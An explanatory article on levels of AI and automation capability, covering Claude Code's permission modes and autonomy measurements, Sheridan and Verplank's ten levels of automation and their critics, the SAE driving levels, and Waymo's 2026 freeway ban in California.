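# Levels of AI capability: grading AI systems from computational aids to agents that act in the world

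## What a level of AI capability measures

A level of AI capability is a grade on a fixed, ordered scale for rating an AI system or one of its functions. Engineers have graded machines this way since the 1970s, starting with remote-controlled undersea vehicles and later including cars, chatbots and software that carries out tasks for its users. Most scales start with a system that only calculates or suggests and end with one that acts for long periods without supervision. Companies announce products by level, and some regulators want to write levels into rules.

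What a level measures depends on the scale. This matters even for a single AI model, because people can use it with more or less supervision. A large language model is a program trained on text that can answer questions and write code. Suppose a programmer asks one why a test is failing. The programmer then opens Claude Code, a coding product from the AI company Anthropic that runs on the same model, and chooses Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the software then asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the evening the programmer switches to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the actions instead, and goes home. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar practice at the vehicle company Nuro, where research agents run overnight and have finished code changes ready for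 human review by morning.

Nothing inside the model changed between the question and the night's work, and a user can change modes in the middle of a session. The model has one level if the grade is for how well it writes code, but three if the grade is for how much the person still has to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore proposes two scales, one for what an agent is technically able to do and another for what an organization allows it to do. Capability here means what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone lets it do so in use.

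### Performance, generality, autonomy and agency

Performance is how well a system does a task. A chess program on a phone that beats nearly everyone who plays chess has very high performance. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, expresses performance as a percentile of adults who already have the skill, so it would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent adults. The choice of comparison group greatly affects the percentile. Most adults have never written code, so even a mediocre programming model would rank very high among all adults.

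Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. The chess program has almost none, while a chatbot that drafts letters, explains a tax form and plans a week of meals has a good deal. Because a system's range depends on the performance required, calling it "general" means little without naming the standard. A chatbot may meet a beginner's standard on nearly everything but a professional's standard in only a few subjects.

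Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a user's involvement. A thermostat has a lot of autonomy, since it can run all winter untouched, even though it can do very little. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), use the term for the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without a user's involvement. They define the user as whoever makes the original request, which may be a person or another AI system.

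Autonomy in use can rise without any sudden improvement in the underlying model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone would probably have produced a jump at each one. Use of full automatic approval also increased with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. Anthropic concedes that working time is a rough proxy for autonomy, because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner. The approval figures are also dated, because manual approval was then the default and users had to choose to turn it off. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default on several plans,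 so an unattended session may mean only that the user left the settings alone.

Agency is the range of actions a system can take in its environment. A voice assistant that can unlock the front door and order groceries has more agency than one that can only set kitchen timers. Philosophers generally use the word for the capacity to act intentionally. Feng, McDonald and Zhang keep that broad sense, but for governing AI they find it useful to focus on the actions available to the system. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator, but processes large volumes of sums in the background with no one watching, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy, so they treat agency and autonomy as separate design decisions.

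Many writers use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. For example, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for automated research, describes an "autonomy ladder" that distinguishes degrees of agency. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" either. They point out that OpenAI's wording emphasizes completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a model's control over its own process and tools. A workable minimal definition of an AI agent is a system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment to complete a task. This definition leaves open how many actions are available to the system and how closely anyone supervises them.

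### Two meanings of "tool"

"Tool" causes a similar muddle, because it can refer to the AI or to something the AI operates.

A person uses AI as a tool when they control the task and hand over small parts of it. Morris and colleagues give as examples a grammar checker, a search engine and an app that translates a street sign. The word "tool" in this sense describes a modest role and tends to appear near the bottom of a scale. The scale in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, for example, runs from "tool" through "analyst" to "scientist".

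Engineers who build agents use "tool" differently, to mean a function that the AI system can call, such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions. More tools of this kind mean more agency, so the word in this sense is associated with higher levels on the scale. Tool use, properly speaking, means an AI system calling other software or devices. The model that worked overnight used tools in this sense for hours, while the model that explained the failing test was itself the programmer's tool and may have used none.

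### Order without distance

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what their numbers represent. The numbers on football players' shirts only identify the players. Ranks show order. Degrees Celsius show order and have equal steps. Kilograms have both of these properties and a true zero, so four kilograms is twice two kilograms.

AI levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are. Level 4 is above level 2, but the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses the Mohs scale as its example, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, though equal gaps between the numbers have no physical meaning. Even if the steps between AI levels were equal, that would not by itself make level 4 twice level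 2. Celsius degrees are equal steps, but an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

Stevens's formal test is that on an ordinal scale, one can replace every grade *x* with *f(x)*, where *f* is any increasing function, and lose no information. The labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could equally be 1, 2, 3, 4, 10. Suppose company A runs three agents, all at level 3, while company B runs two at level 1 and one at level 5. The averages are 3 for A and about 2.3 for B, so A looks more advanced. Relabeling the top grade as 10 raises B's average to 4, which puts B ahead although no agent has changed. A's median stays above B's under any permitted relabeling.

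Stevens was willing to allow averages because they are often useful in practice, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Anthropic took that risk when it had its Claude model score the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10 and then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Automated checks on system health averaged 8.0, and monitoring email for urgent messages averaged 7.5. We can't tell from these averages how much autonomy the half-point difference represents. It is safer to use them to sort actions roughly into high and low autonomy.

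More recently, Larroulet Philippi (2021) argues in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* that the distinction between ranks and equal steps is too sharp, and a poor guide to how scientists measure things in practice. Hurricane categories support the point, because people know something about the distances between them. Schott, Landsea and colleagues report in *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* that damage rises by about a factor of four with each category, so a category 4 storm does about sixteen times the damage of a category 2. Meteorologists can work this out because they also have wind speeds in miles per hour and records of damage. Many AI scales have only a one-sentence description of each grade, which isn't enough to work out the distances between grades.

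### An order of what?

Hurricanes also show the problem with ranking several properties at once. Early versions of the scale tied each category to both wind speed and a range of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm drives ashore. Hurricane Charley struck Florida in 2004 as a category 4 storm with a surge of about 7 feet, while Hurricane Ike reached Texas in 2008 as a category 2 with a surge of about 20 feet. Ike was far larger than Charley, and size affects surge in a way that peak wind speed does not capture. Schott and colleagues removed surge and central pressure from the scale, partly to reduce public confusion, and kept only wind. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* page now warns that the rating leaves out surge, flooding and tornadoes, any of which can kill.

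Likewise, when two AI systems differ in two properties, one clearly ranks higher only if it is at least as high on both and higher on one. The calculator agent has more autonomy and the tool-rich agent has more agency, so neither ranks higher until someone decides how to weigh autonomy against agency. Designers who place every system on a single ladder, or one ordered list, make that decision whether or not they state it.

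A single ladder can be defended if the properties rise together in practice, so that better systems also get more tools and less supervision. One number then loses very little information. Statisticians call a related pattern a Guttman scale, a set of yes-or-no items in which anyone who passes a hard item has also passed all the easier ones. Whether real systems follow such a pattern is an empirical question, and the answer may change from one year's products to the next. A coding agent whose user can change its autonomy with a keystroke is already hard to fit to that pattern.

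Some recent schemes avoid the problem by stating what they rank. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades the degree of human intervention in research and specifies that its levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an AI model for mathematics and search, grades the autonomy of the AI systems that helped build the model and distinguishes this from the quality of their output. Those systems reached level 4 in operational work such as running experiments but only level 2 in designing the model's architecture, a difference that a single grade for the whole project would have hidden.

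### What the scales are for

Engineers need levels to decide how much of a job to give the machine when they design a system. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how an operator's control of an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms varies with the degree of automation. Morris and colleagues wanted levels for more purposes, including comparing models, giving regulators clear criteria, making predictions, and telling people how far AI has come. Interest in using levels for regulation is recent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report how autonomously AI carries out each category of their research tasks, and notes that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making similar reports mandatory.

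A scale that serves one of these purposes may fail at another. Anthropic already publishes automation levels for its research, but only as shares of the total. Those shares give the public a rough idea, though they would not help a regulator find a line of research in which AI leads every task. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that companies flag such cases. Forecasting from a descriptive scale is also risky. The driving levels describe what a vehicle's system does, and they don't imply that level 3 products must follow level 2 products to market. A design scale that helps a developer decide when an agent should consult its user gives an insurer little idea of the damage the agent could do.

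### Timeline, 1978 to 2026

- **1978:** Sheridan and Verplank publish their levels of automation.
- **2000:** Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens publish a broader model of automation levels.
- **July 2012:** The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) goes to the Pentagon; the Board recommends abandoning levels of autonomy.
- **January 2014:** SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) introduces the driving levels.
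- **April 2021:** SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) revises them.
- **2023:** Anthropic introduces its AI Safety Levels.
- **November 2023:** Morris and colleagues release the first version of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence).
- **July 2024:** OpenAI's five stages become public.
- **March 2025:** The evaluation group METR proposes measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete.
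- **June 2025:** Feng, McDonald and Zhang release their autonomy levels for AI agents.
- **July 2026:** *Separating Capability from Permission* proposes separate scales for ability and permission.
- **August 2026:** *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* sets out autonomy levels for scientific research.
- **September 2026:** *ZGCM-1* applies autonomy levels to AI development, and SAE International issues a new edition of the driving levels.
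- **November 2026:** *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes automation levels for public reporting.

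## The ten levels of automation and their rejection by Pentagon advisers

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank worked in the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between March 1977 and June 1978, they studied how people on the surface could use remote-controlled vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms to do jobs on the seabed, such as finding and recovering lost objects. Their 188-page report covers undersea tasks, control hardware, programming languages and theories of how operators behave, and it presents the ten levels of automation in a single table.

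Deeper work put human divers' lives at risk and needed costly support equipment, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. Remote-controlled vehicles, or teleoperators, avoided the danger, but their cameras were of little use in muddy water, their arms were slow, and signals arrived late. Fixed automation like that used in factories could not handle tasks that differed each time, and nobody knew how to build a robot intelligent enough to work alone. The MIT engineers therefore wanted what they called supervisory control, in which a computer would take over parts of the job for short periods while a person watched and stayed ready to step in.

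T. L. Brooks was building such a system in the same laboratory. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and started a stored program. The hand gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still attached, so the program turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

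### The ten levels in two versions

The 1978 table covers a single elementary decision, such as which action to take next. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a shorter list, which became the most cited version. The wording of the two differs in several places.

| Level | 1978 table | 2000 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
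| 2 | The computer helps by finding the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps find the options and suggests one, which the human can ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
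| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must report what it did | The computer acts, then must inform the human |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks | The computer acts and informs the human only if asked |
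| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides the human should know | The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | The computer decides everything and ignores the human |

Suppose a remote vehicle finds a leak at a wellhead with eight valves, and someone has to decide which one to close. At level 3 on the 2000 list, the computer narrows the choice to three valves, and the operator picks one and closes it with the vehicle's arm. At level 5 the computer picks valve four, and the arm closes it only if the operator approves. At level 6 the computer announces that the arm will close valve four in thirty seconds unless the operator stops it. At level 10 the arm closes valve four, and the operator may never find out.

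If the operator is away, the leak continues at level 5, but at level 6 the computer closes the valve. The same program could run at both levels, because the scale measures the computer's autonomy, not the quality of its choices.

### What the short list left out

The 1978 table had one column for what the human does and another for what the computer does, with arrows between them. At level 2, for example, the human asks for options, the computer finds them, and the human selects one and starts the action. An engineer could follow the arrows and check whether the screen or the control stick allowed each handover. The 2000 list has no columns or arrows. Every line describes what the computer does, and the human appears mostly as someone who approves the action, vetoes it or is told about it afterwards.

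Level 1 changed most. In the 1978 version, the human makes the decisions and the computer carries them out, because a teleoperator always works through a machine. Brooks's nut program comes close to this, since the operator had already decided what to do. In the 2000 version, the human gets no help. Both versions still circulate. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, and Designing Buildings, one for the construction industry, include the computer at level 1, while an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary lists no assistance at that level.

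Level 6 also became less forgiving, because "plenty of time" to stop an action is a safety requirement, while a "restricted" time is closer to a warning. Readers could also easily miss that the list applies only to a single decision, and take it as a way to grade an entire vehicle.

### Four functions, each with its own level

In the 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves argued against giving a whole system one level. They noted that the list mainly concerns choosing and carrying out actions, but a machine can also help someone gather and interpret information beforehand. They divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function gets its own level, so a system is described by a profile of four levels.

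A hospital ward might have a profile like this:

- **Acquiring information, high:** sensors record heart rate and blood pressure around the clock.
- **Analyzing it, medium:** software combines the readings and suggests a diagnosis, which a doctor checks.
- **Deciding, low:** the doctor chooses the treatment without advice from the software.
- **Acting, high:** a pump delivers the drug at the rate the doctor has set.

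Another ward could do the reverse, with a doctor making the diagnosis unaided and software then selecting the standard treatment. As with the calculator agent and the tool-rich agent, neither ward ranks higher until someone weighs one property against another. The four-function model gives no rule for doing so.

### Experiments on normal running and on failure

Designers mostly wanted to know how much to automate. Endsley and Kaber tested this with 30 people on a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999). They split the task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and varied whether the person, the computer or both did each part. The automation failed several times during the trials. They measured performance, workload and situation awareness, which is how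 well an operator understands what the system is doing and what will happen next.

Automating implementation improved performance most while the system worked normally. It also made recovery from failures worse, because the operator was no longer doing that part of the task. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but performance rose only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options together, they did significantly worse than when either did it alone. This is a problem for treating the levels as a single scale, because the middle level was worse than both ends.

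A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that as the degree of automation (DOA) increases, people and machines together perform better in routine operation but worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and they summarize and defend the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

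The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, counting both a higher level of automation and the automation of a later function as more. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 when two rankings are exactly opposite to +1 when they agree completely. Routine performance tended to improve with more automation (average tau 0.51 across 16 experiments). Performance after a failure, when people had to take over by hand, tended to get worse (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29 across 11), although two of those experiments found the opposite.

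The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyzed information with automation that also chose the action, where tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. On this evidence, an operator who still has to choose actions copes better when the computer stops working. But at most three of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 could easily change with more data. The method also recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so the averages don't measure how much worse a failure becomes. The ranking worked only because no experiment compared a high level of an early function with a low level of a later one, as a comparison of the two hospital wards would.

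### Do the results apply to experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that most of the people in these experiments were students. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. In an experiment with professional air traffic controllers, automation had no measurable relation to performance, workload or awareness. In an experiment with airline pilots, more automation improved routine performance, but that experiment contributed no result for failures.

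The same two researchers then analyzed data from a full nuclear power plant simulator, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they report that situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. They did not find the expected effects on workload or on how crews handled failures.

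Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, and their best argument is that the automation did not fail. The crews used a computerized system that helped them work through procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. It kept working in the failure scenario, in which a valve in the plant failed to close. The lumberjack effect is a prediction about what happens when the automation itself fails. If anything, a working aid should make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

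They also questioned the measure of awareness, in which operators judged which plant readings mattered most. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the model predicts.

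These flaws seriously weaken the nuclear study as a refutation, but they don't fill the gap in the original evidence. Wickens and colleagues accept that there were few experiments with real operators and that the question remains open. Some later writers omit this caveat. Johnson (2025), for example, describes the trade-offs as clear in a paper on industrial systems. The meta-analysis gives a hospital or power company good reason to rehearse failures, but it can't be used to estimate how badly its own staff would perform.

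### The Pentagon's advisers reject levels

The Defense Science Board is a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force on autonomy reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had paid for, and concluded in 2012 that they were not particularly helpful for designing systems and in some ways counterproductive.

The Board mainly objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the person operating or supervising it. Levels also wrongly imply, the Board argued, that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that engineers can design a class of vehicles to run at one level for an entire mission. In practice, a drone might take off automatically, follow a planned route with occasional supervision, and then need a person to decide what its camera has found. It can also be at two levels at once, steering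 itself while a person interprets the pictures.

According to the Board, programs that used levels as a development roadmap had produced machines that performed specific functions but coped badly with surprises. It linked brittle designs more generally to rising staffing and training costs, and to deaths from friendly fire. It is hard to say how much of this came from thinking in levels, because the Board also blamed the wartime rush to send systems into combat before anyone had worked out how to use or test them properly.

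The criticism fits some schemes better than others. The 1978 table had a separate column for the human and covered one decision at a time, and the 2000 model allowed four levels at once. Neither requires a vehicle to stay at one level for a whole mission. However, people copied the short list, which is easily read as requiring this when it appears on its own.

### Three views in place of a level

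The Board instead recommended that designers examine each system from three views. It offered this framework as a starting point for the department to refine.

The first follows the chain of command. A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors, a section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the overall situation and prepares for contingencies. For each job, designers decide which tasks to give the computer, which to leave to the person and which the two should share. Greater autonomy in one vehicle can make coordination at higher levels more important, so a design that reduces the operator's work may add to the section leader's.

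The second view follows the mission over time. Most work on military autonomy had focused on the routine middle of a mission, such as flying a planned path. The Board saw missed opportunities at the beginning and end, and whenever new targets, bad weather or damage to the vehicle forced a change of plan.

The third view covers trade-offs across the whole system and adds the most information beyond a level of automation. The Board listed five trade-offs with their benefits and possible side effects. Tuning a system for situations its designers understand makes its results more precise but leaves it brittle in other situations. Efficient planning saves computation but can lock the system into the wrong plan. Distributing control lets people act at the appropriate level of command but requires a lot of coordination. The fourth trade-off is between local and global views, where the risks are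 too much data and slower decisions. The fifth is between short-term and long-term goals, where collaboration can break down. Designers often make these choices without noticing, and the Board wanted them written into requirements and reviews.

This takes far more work than assigning a number, and two finished designs may be hard to compare. It suits an office buying drones better than a newspaper reader who wants to know how advanced the drones are.

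### Interdependence analysis

The Board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to go further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The myths it lists include the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels give a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps. The paper also separates a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom from outside control, much as *Separating Capability from Permission* later did for AI agents.

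Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich developed an alternative called interdependence analysis. A designer breaks a job into small steps and lists what each step requires, such as recognizing a valve or turning its handle. The designer judges whether the machine can meet each requirement reliably, unreliably, only with help, or not at all. The designer then considers whether a person could assist, and whether that help would be essential or would just make the step faster or more reliable. Finally, the designer repeats the analysis with the person doing the step and the machine helping.

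At the wellhead, the arm might turn a handle reliably but sometimes reach for the wrong valve in muddy water, where an operator can often pick out the right one on a screen. The operator needs to see which valve the arm has selected, anticipate its next move, and redirect it before it grips. Johnson and Bradshaw's group calls these needs observability, predictability and directability. A level of 5 or 6 would specify who makes the final decision about the valve, but not what the operator needs to make that decision well.

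Their group used this approach in a 2013 virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and finished first among 26 teams. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the win came from the method and how much from the team's skill. The tables also grow with every step of the job, and they don't produce a grade that buyers or regulators could use to compare products.

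### The case for keeping levels

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich made their case in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber, who co-authored the 1999 experiment. Kaber conceded that individual experiments had conflicting results, but argued that levels were handy and that designers had nothing better. As a remedy, he proposed more detailed models. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) also defended the approach and argued that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

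Jamieson and Skraaning were not convinced that a convenient model is worth keeping if it predicts badly, especially where mistakes can kill. They cited a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels and later abandoned them. Pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't fall into a single order. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone in the room found levels of automation useful, and no one said yes.

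Sheridan wrote in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the 1978 table was meant to counter the popular belief that a system is either automated or it isn't, and was never intended to guide design. It succeeded in that purpose, and the failed predictions count against what later researchers tried to do with it. Kaber could also cite the car industry, where manufacturers and regulators had recently adopted the driving levels. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that it remained to be seen whether levels would work any better for driving than they had in aviation and drilling.

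## The six levels of driving automation

The six driving levels come from J3016, a set of definitions that SAE International, an association of engineers and other technical experts, first issued in 2014. They run from level 0 (no driving automation) to level 5 (full driving automation). J3016 grades who does the continuous work of driving on a public road, rather than who makes a single decision, as the 1978 table did. SAE's committee wanted to clarify what the human driver still has to do, help lawmakers decide which vehicles a rule covers, and give engineers a shorthand. J3016 is voluntary and sets no minimum for how well a car must drive.

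### How a feature gets its level

The committee uses the term "dynamic driving task" for the whole job of driving. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards and responding to them, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination or departure time. To count as driving automation, a system has to perform its part of this task continuously and react to traffic. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control holds a speed without reacting to the car in front, so a car with only these features is at level 0.

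Anyone who knows how the maker designed a feature can find its level by asking four questions in order:

1. Who steers and controls speed? If the driver does both, the level is 0. If the feature does one of the two, the level is 1. If the feature does both at once, go on to the next question.
2. Who watches the road? The committee's term is object and event detection and response, which covers both noticing a cyclist and reacting properly. If the driver still has to complete this job, the level is 2. If the feature does all of it, go on.
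3. Who takes over when something goes wrong? The system may break down, or the car may be about to leave the conditions it can handle. The response is called the fallback. It means either carrying on driving by hand or reaching a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. If the feature relies on a person for this even some of the time, the level is 3. If it can always reach a safe stop by itself, go on.
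4. Does the feature work everywhere? Most features have an operational design domain, or operating domain for short: the roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day for which engineers designed them. With any such limit, the level is 4. A level 5 feature works wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, so a white-out snowstorm may still stop it.

Four features show how the answers combine. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford's BlueCruise is a supervised highway assistant, which *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) identifies as level 2. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot takes over the driving on approved German motorways. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

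| Feature | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating domain | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Feature controls speed, driver steers | Driver | Driver | Limited | 1 |
| BlueCruise | Feature | Driver | Driver | Limited | 2 |
| Drive Pilot | Feature | Feature | Person in the driver's seat | Limited | 3 |
| Waymo robotaxi | Feature | Feature | Feature | Limited | 4 |

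Some level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so levels 2 and 3 can look identical from the passenger seat. But at level 2 the person at the wheel must watch the road the whole time, while at level 3 they can look away, and at level 4 they can go to sleep. The person at level 3 must still notice an alarm and respond to it, much as people notice a ringing phone without having watched it. The feature keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alarm.

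Robotaxi companies also employ people who help the cars remotely, and the kind of help they give can change a car's level. If a car stops at roadworks and a remote worker sends it a new path, the car is still doing the driving and stays at level 4. If it sometimes needs the remote worker to take over the driving, it is level 3, even with no one inside. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists the line between levels 3 and 4 and the new terms for remote support among the main changes in that year's edition.

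### The maker's intention decides

Each level applies to a driving feature rather than to the whole car, so one car can have features at different levels. The same vehicle might offer level 1 cruise control, a level 2 highway assistant, a level 3 traffic jam feature and level 4 valet parking, and its owner can switch them all off and drive at level 0. Calling it "a level 4 car" would mislead people about what it can do on a freeway, because only its valet parking is level 4.

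The manufacturer assigns the level. According to SAE International, no practical set of tests could conclusively establish it, because it reflects which jobs the designers meant the feature to do and which they left to the person. Failures don't automatically change the level. A level 5 feature that comes to a road it can't handle doesn't drop to level 4, and a person who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving is still responsible for the fallback. A level 4 feature also remains level 4 when a company tests it with an employee ready to grab the wheel.

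A driving level is therefore different from capability. Two robotaxis can both be level 4 although one of them crashes far more often.

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected that design intent is easy to abuse. A company can call an unfinished automated driver level 2, let customers supervise it, and so avoid the rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads. The 2021 edition of J3016 explicitly rejects classifying a feature designed for level 4 as level 2 just because someone supervises it during testing. But J3016 is voluntary, and a regulator who suspects a false label can't settle the matter by watching the car drive, because the best evidence of what the designers intended is in the company's own files.

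### Labels or a ranking?

In the 2021 edition, SAE International describes level assignments as "nominal, rather than ordinal". In Stevens's terms, that makes them closer to the numbers on football shirts than to ranks. SAE means that level 4 isn't better or more sophisticated than level 2, and doesn't have to reach the market later. SAE also rules out fractional levels, so a level 3 feature that can stop safely by itself in nearly every situation is still level 3 and shouldn't be called 3.5 or a partial level 4.

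This goes a little too far, because levels 0 to 4 are ordered by how much of the driving the feature does. The committee is right that they aren't ordered by difficulty. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades on routes where barriers keep everything else out. A level 3 feature for open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

The mismatch arises because J3016 uses one set of levels for two properties, who does the driving and where the feature works. The committee acknowledges that these are independent and that it combined them for simplicity. The first three questions are about the division of work, and only the last is about the operating domain. Describing a feature properly therefore requires both its level and its domain. The committee calls this pair a usage specification. "Level 4" alone could describe an airport shuttle or a taxi service covering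 most of a large city.

Carmakers haven't moved up the levels in order. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both put level 3 systems on sale, but S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes both companies as retreating. BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series, and analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from two updated models. The option cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometers an hour, on approved German motorways. The manufacturer is also liable while a level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at level 2. Both companies are now putting more effort into advanced level 2 systems.

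The industry sells these systems as "Level 2+", although J3016 has no such level. Chinese carmakers have advertised "L2.9 smart driving", according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The number 2.9 makes sense to a buyer only if the levels are a ranking and 3 is the next step up.

SAE International has revised J3016 since April 2021. The 52-page edition issued in September 2026 keeps the same six levels but has new short descriptions. Level 2, previously "Partial Driving Automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed that needs continual supervision. Level 4 is described as automated driving under defined conditions, with no human driving needed to reduce risk. The new descriptions are much clearer about people's own role, though according to a note they are not the definitions. The scope statement now also specifies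 that J3016 is not a safety standard. The version that SAE International publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization dates from August 2021, and work on its successor began in August 2023.

### Waymo loses the freeways

A driving system's operating domain can grow without changing its level. In November 2025, Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, a first for the United States, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Its cars were level 4 both before and after this expansion.

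Waymo's cars soon had trouble with roadworks. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software had failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

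On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel. The taxis kept running on city streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

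The second question covers that job, which the cars had repeatedly done badly. In J3016's example of how it should be done, a level 4 vehicle meets unexpected roadworks, recognizes that it can't proceed, and asks a remote worker for a way around. Waymo's cars instead drove into the closure. They are still level 4, because Waymo designed them to watch the road and handle the fallback themselves. The cars in the freeway tests are also level 4, even though there is a person at the wheel.

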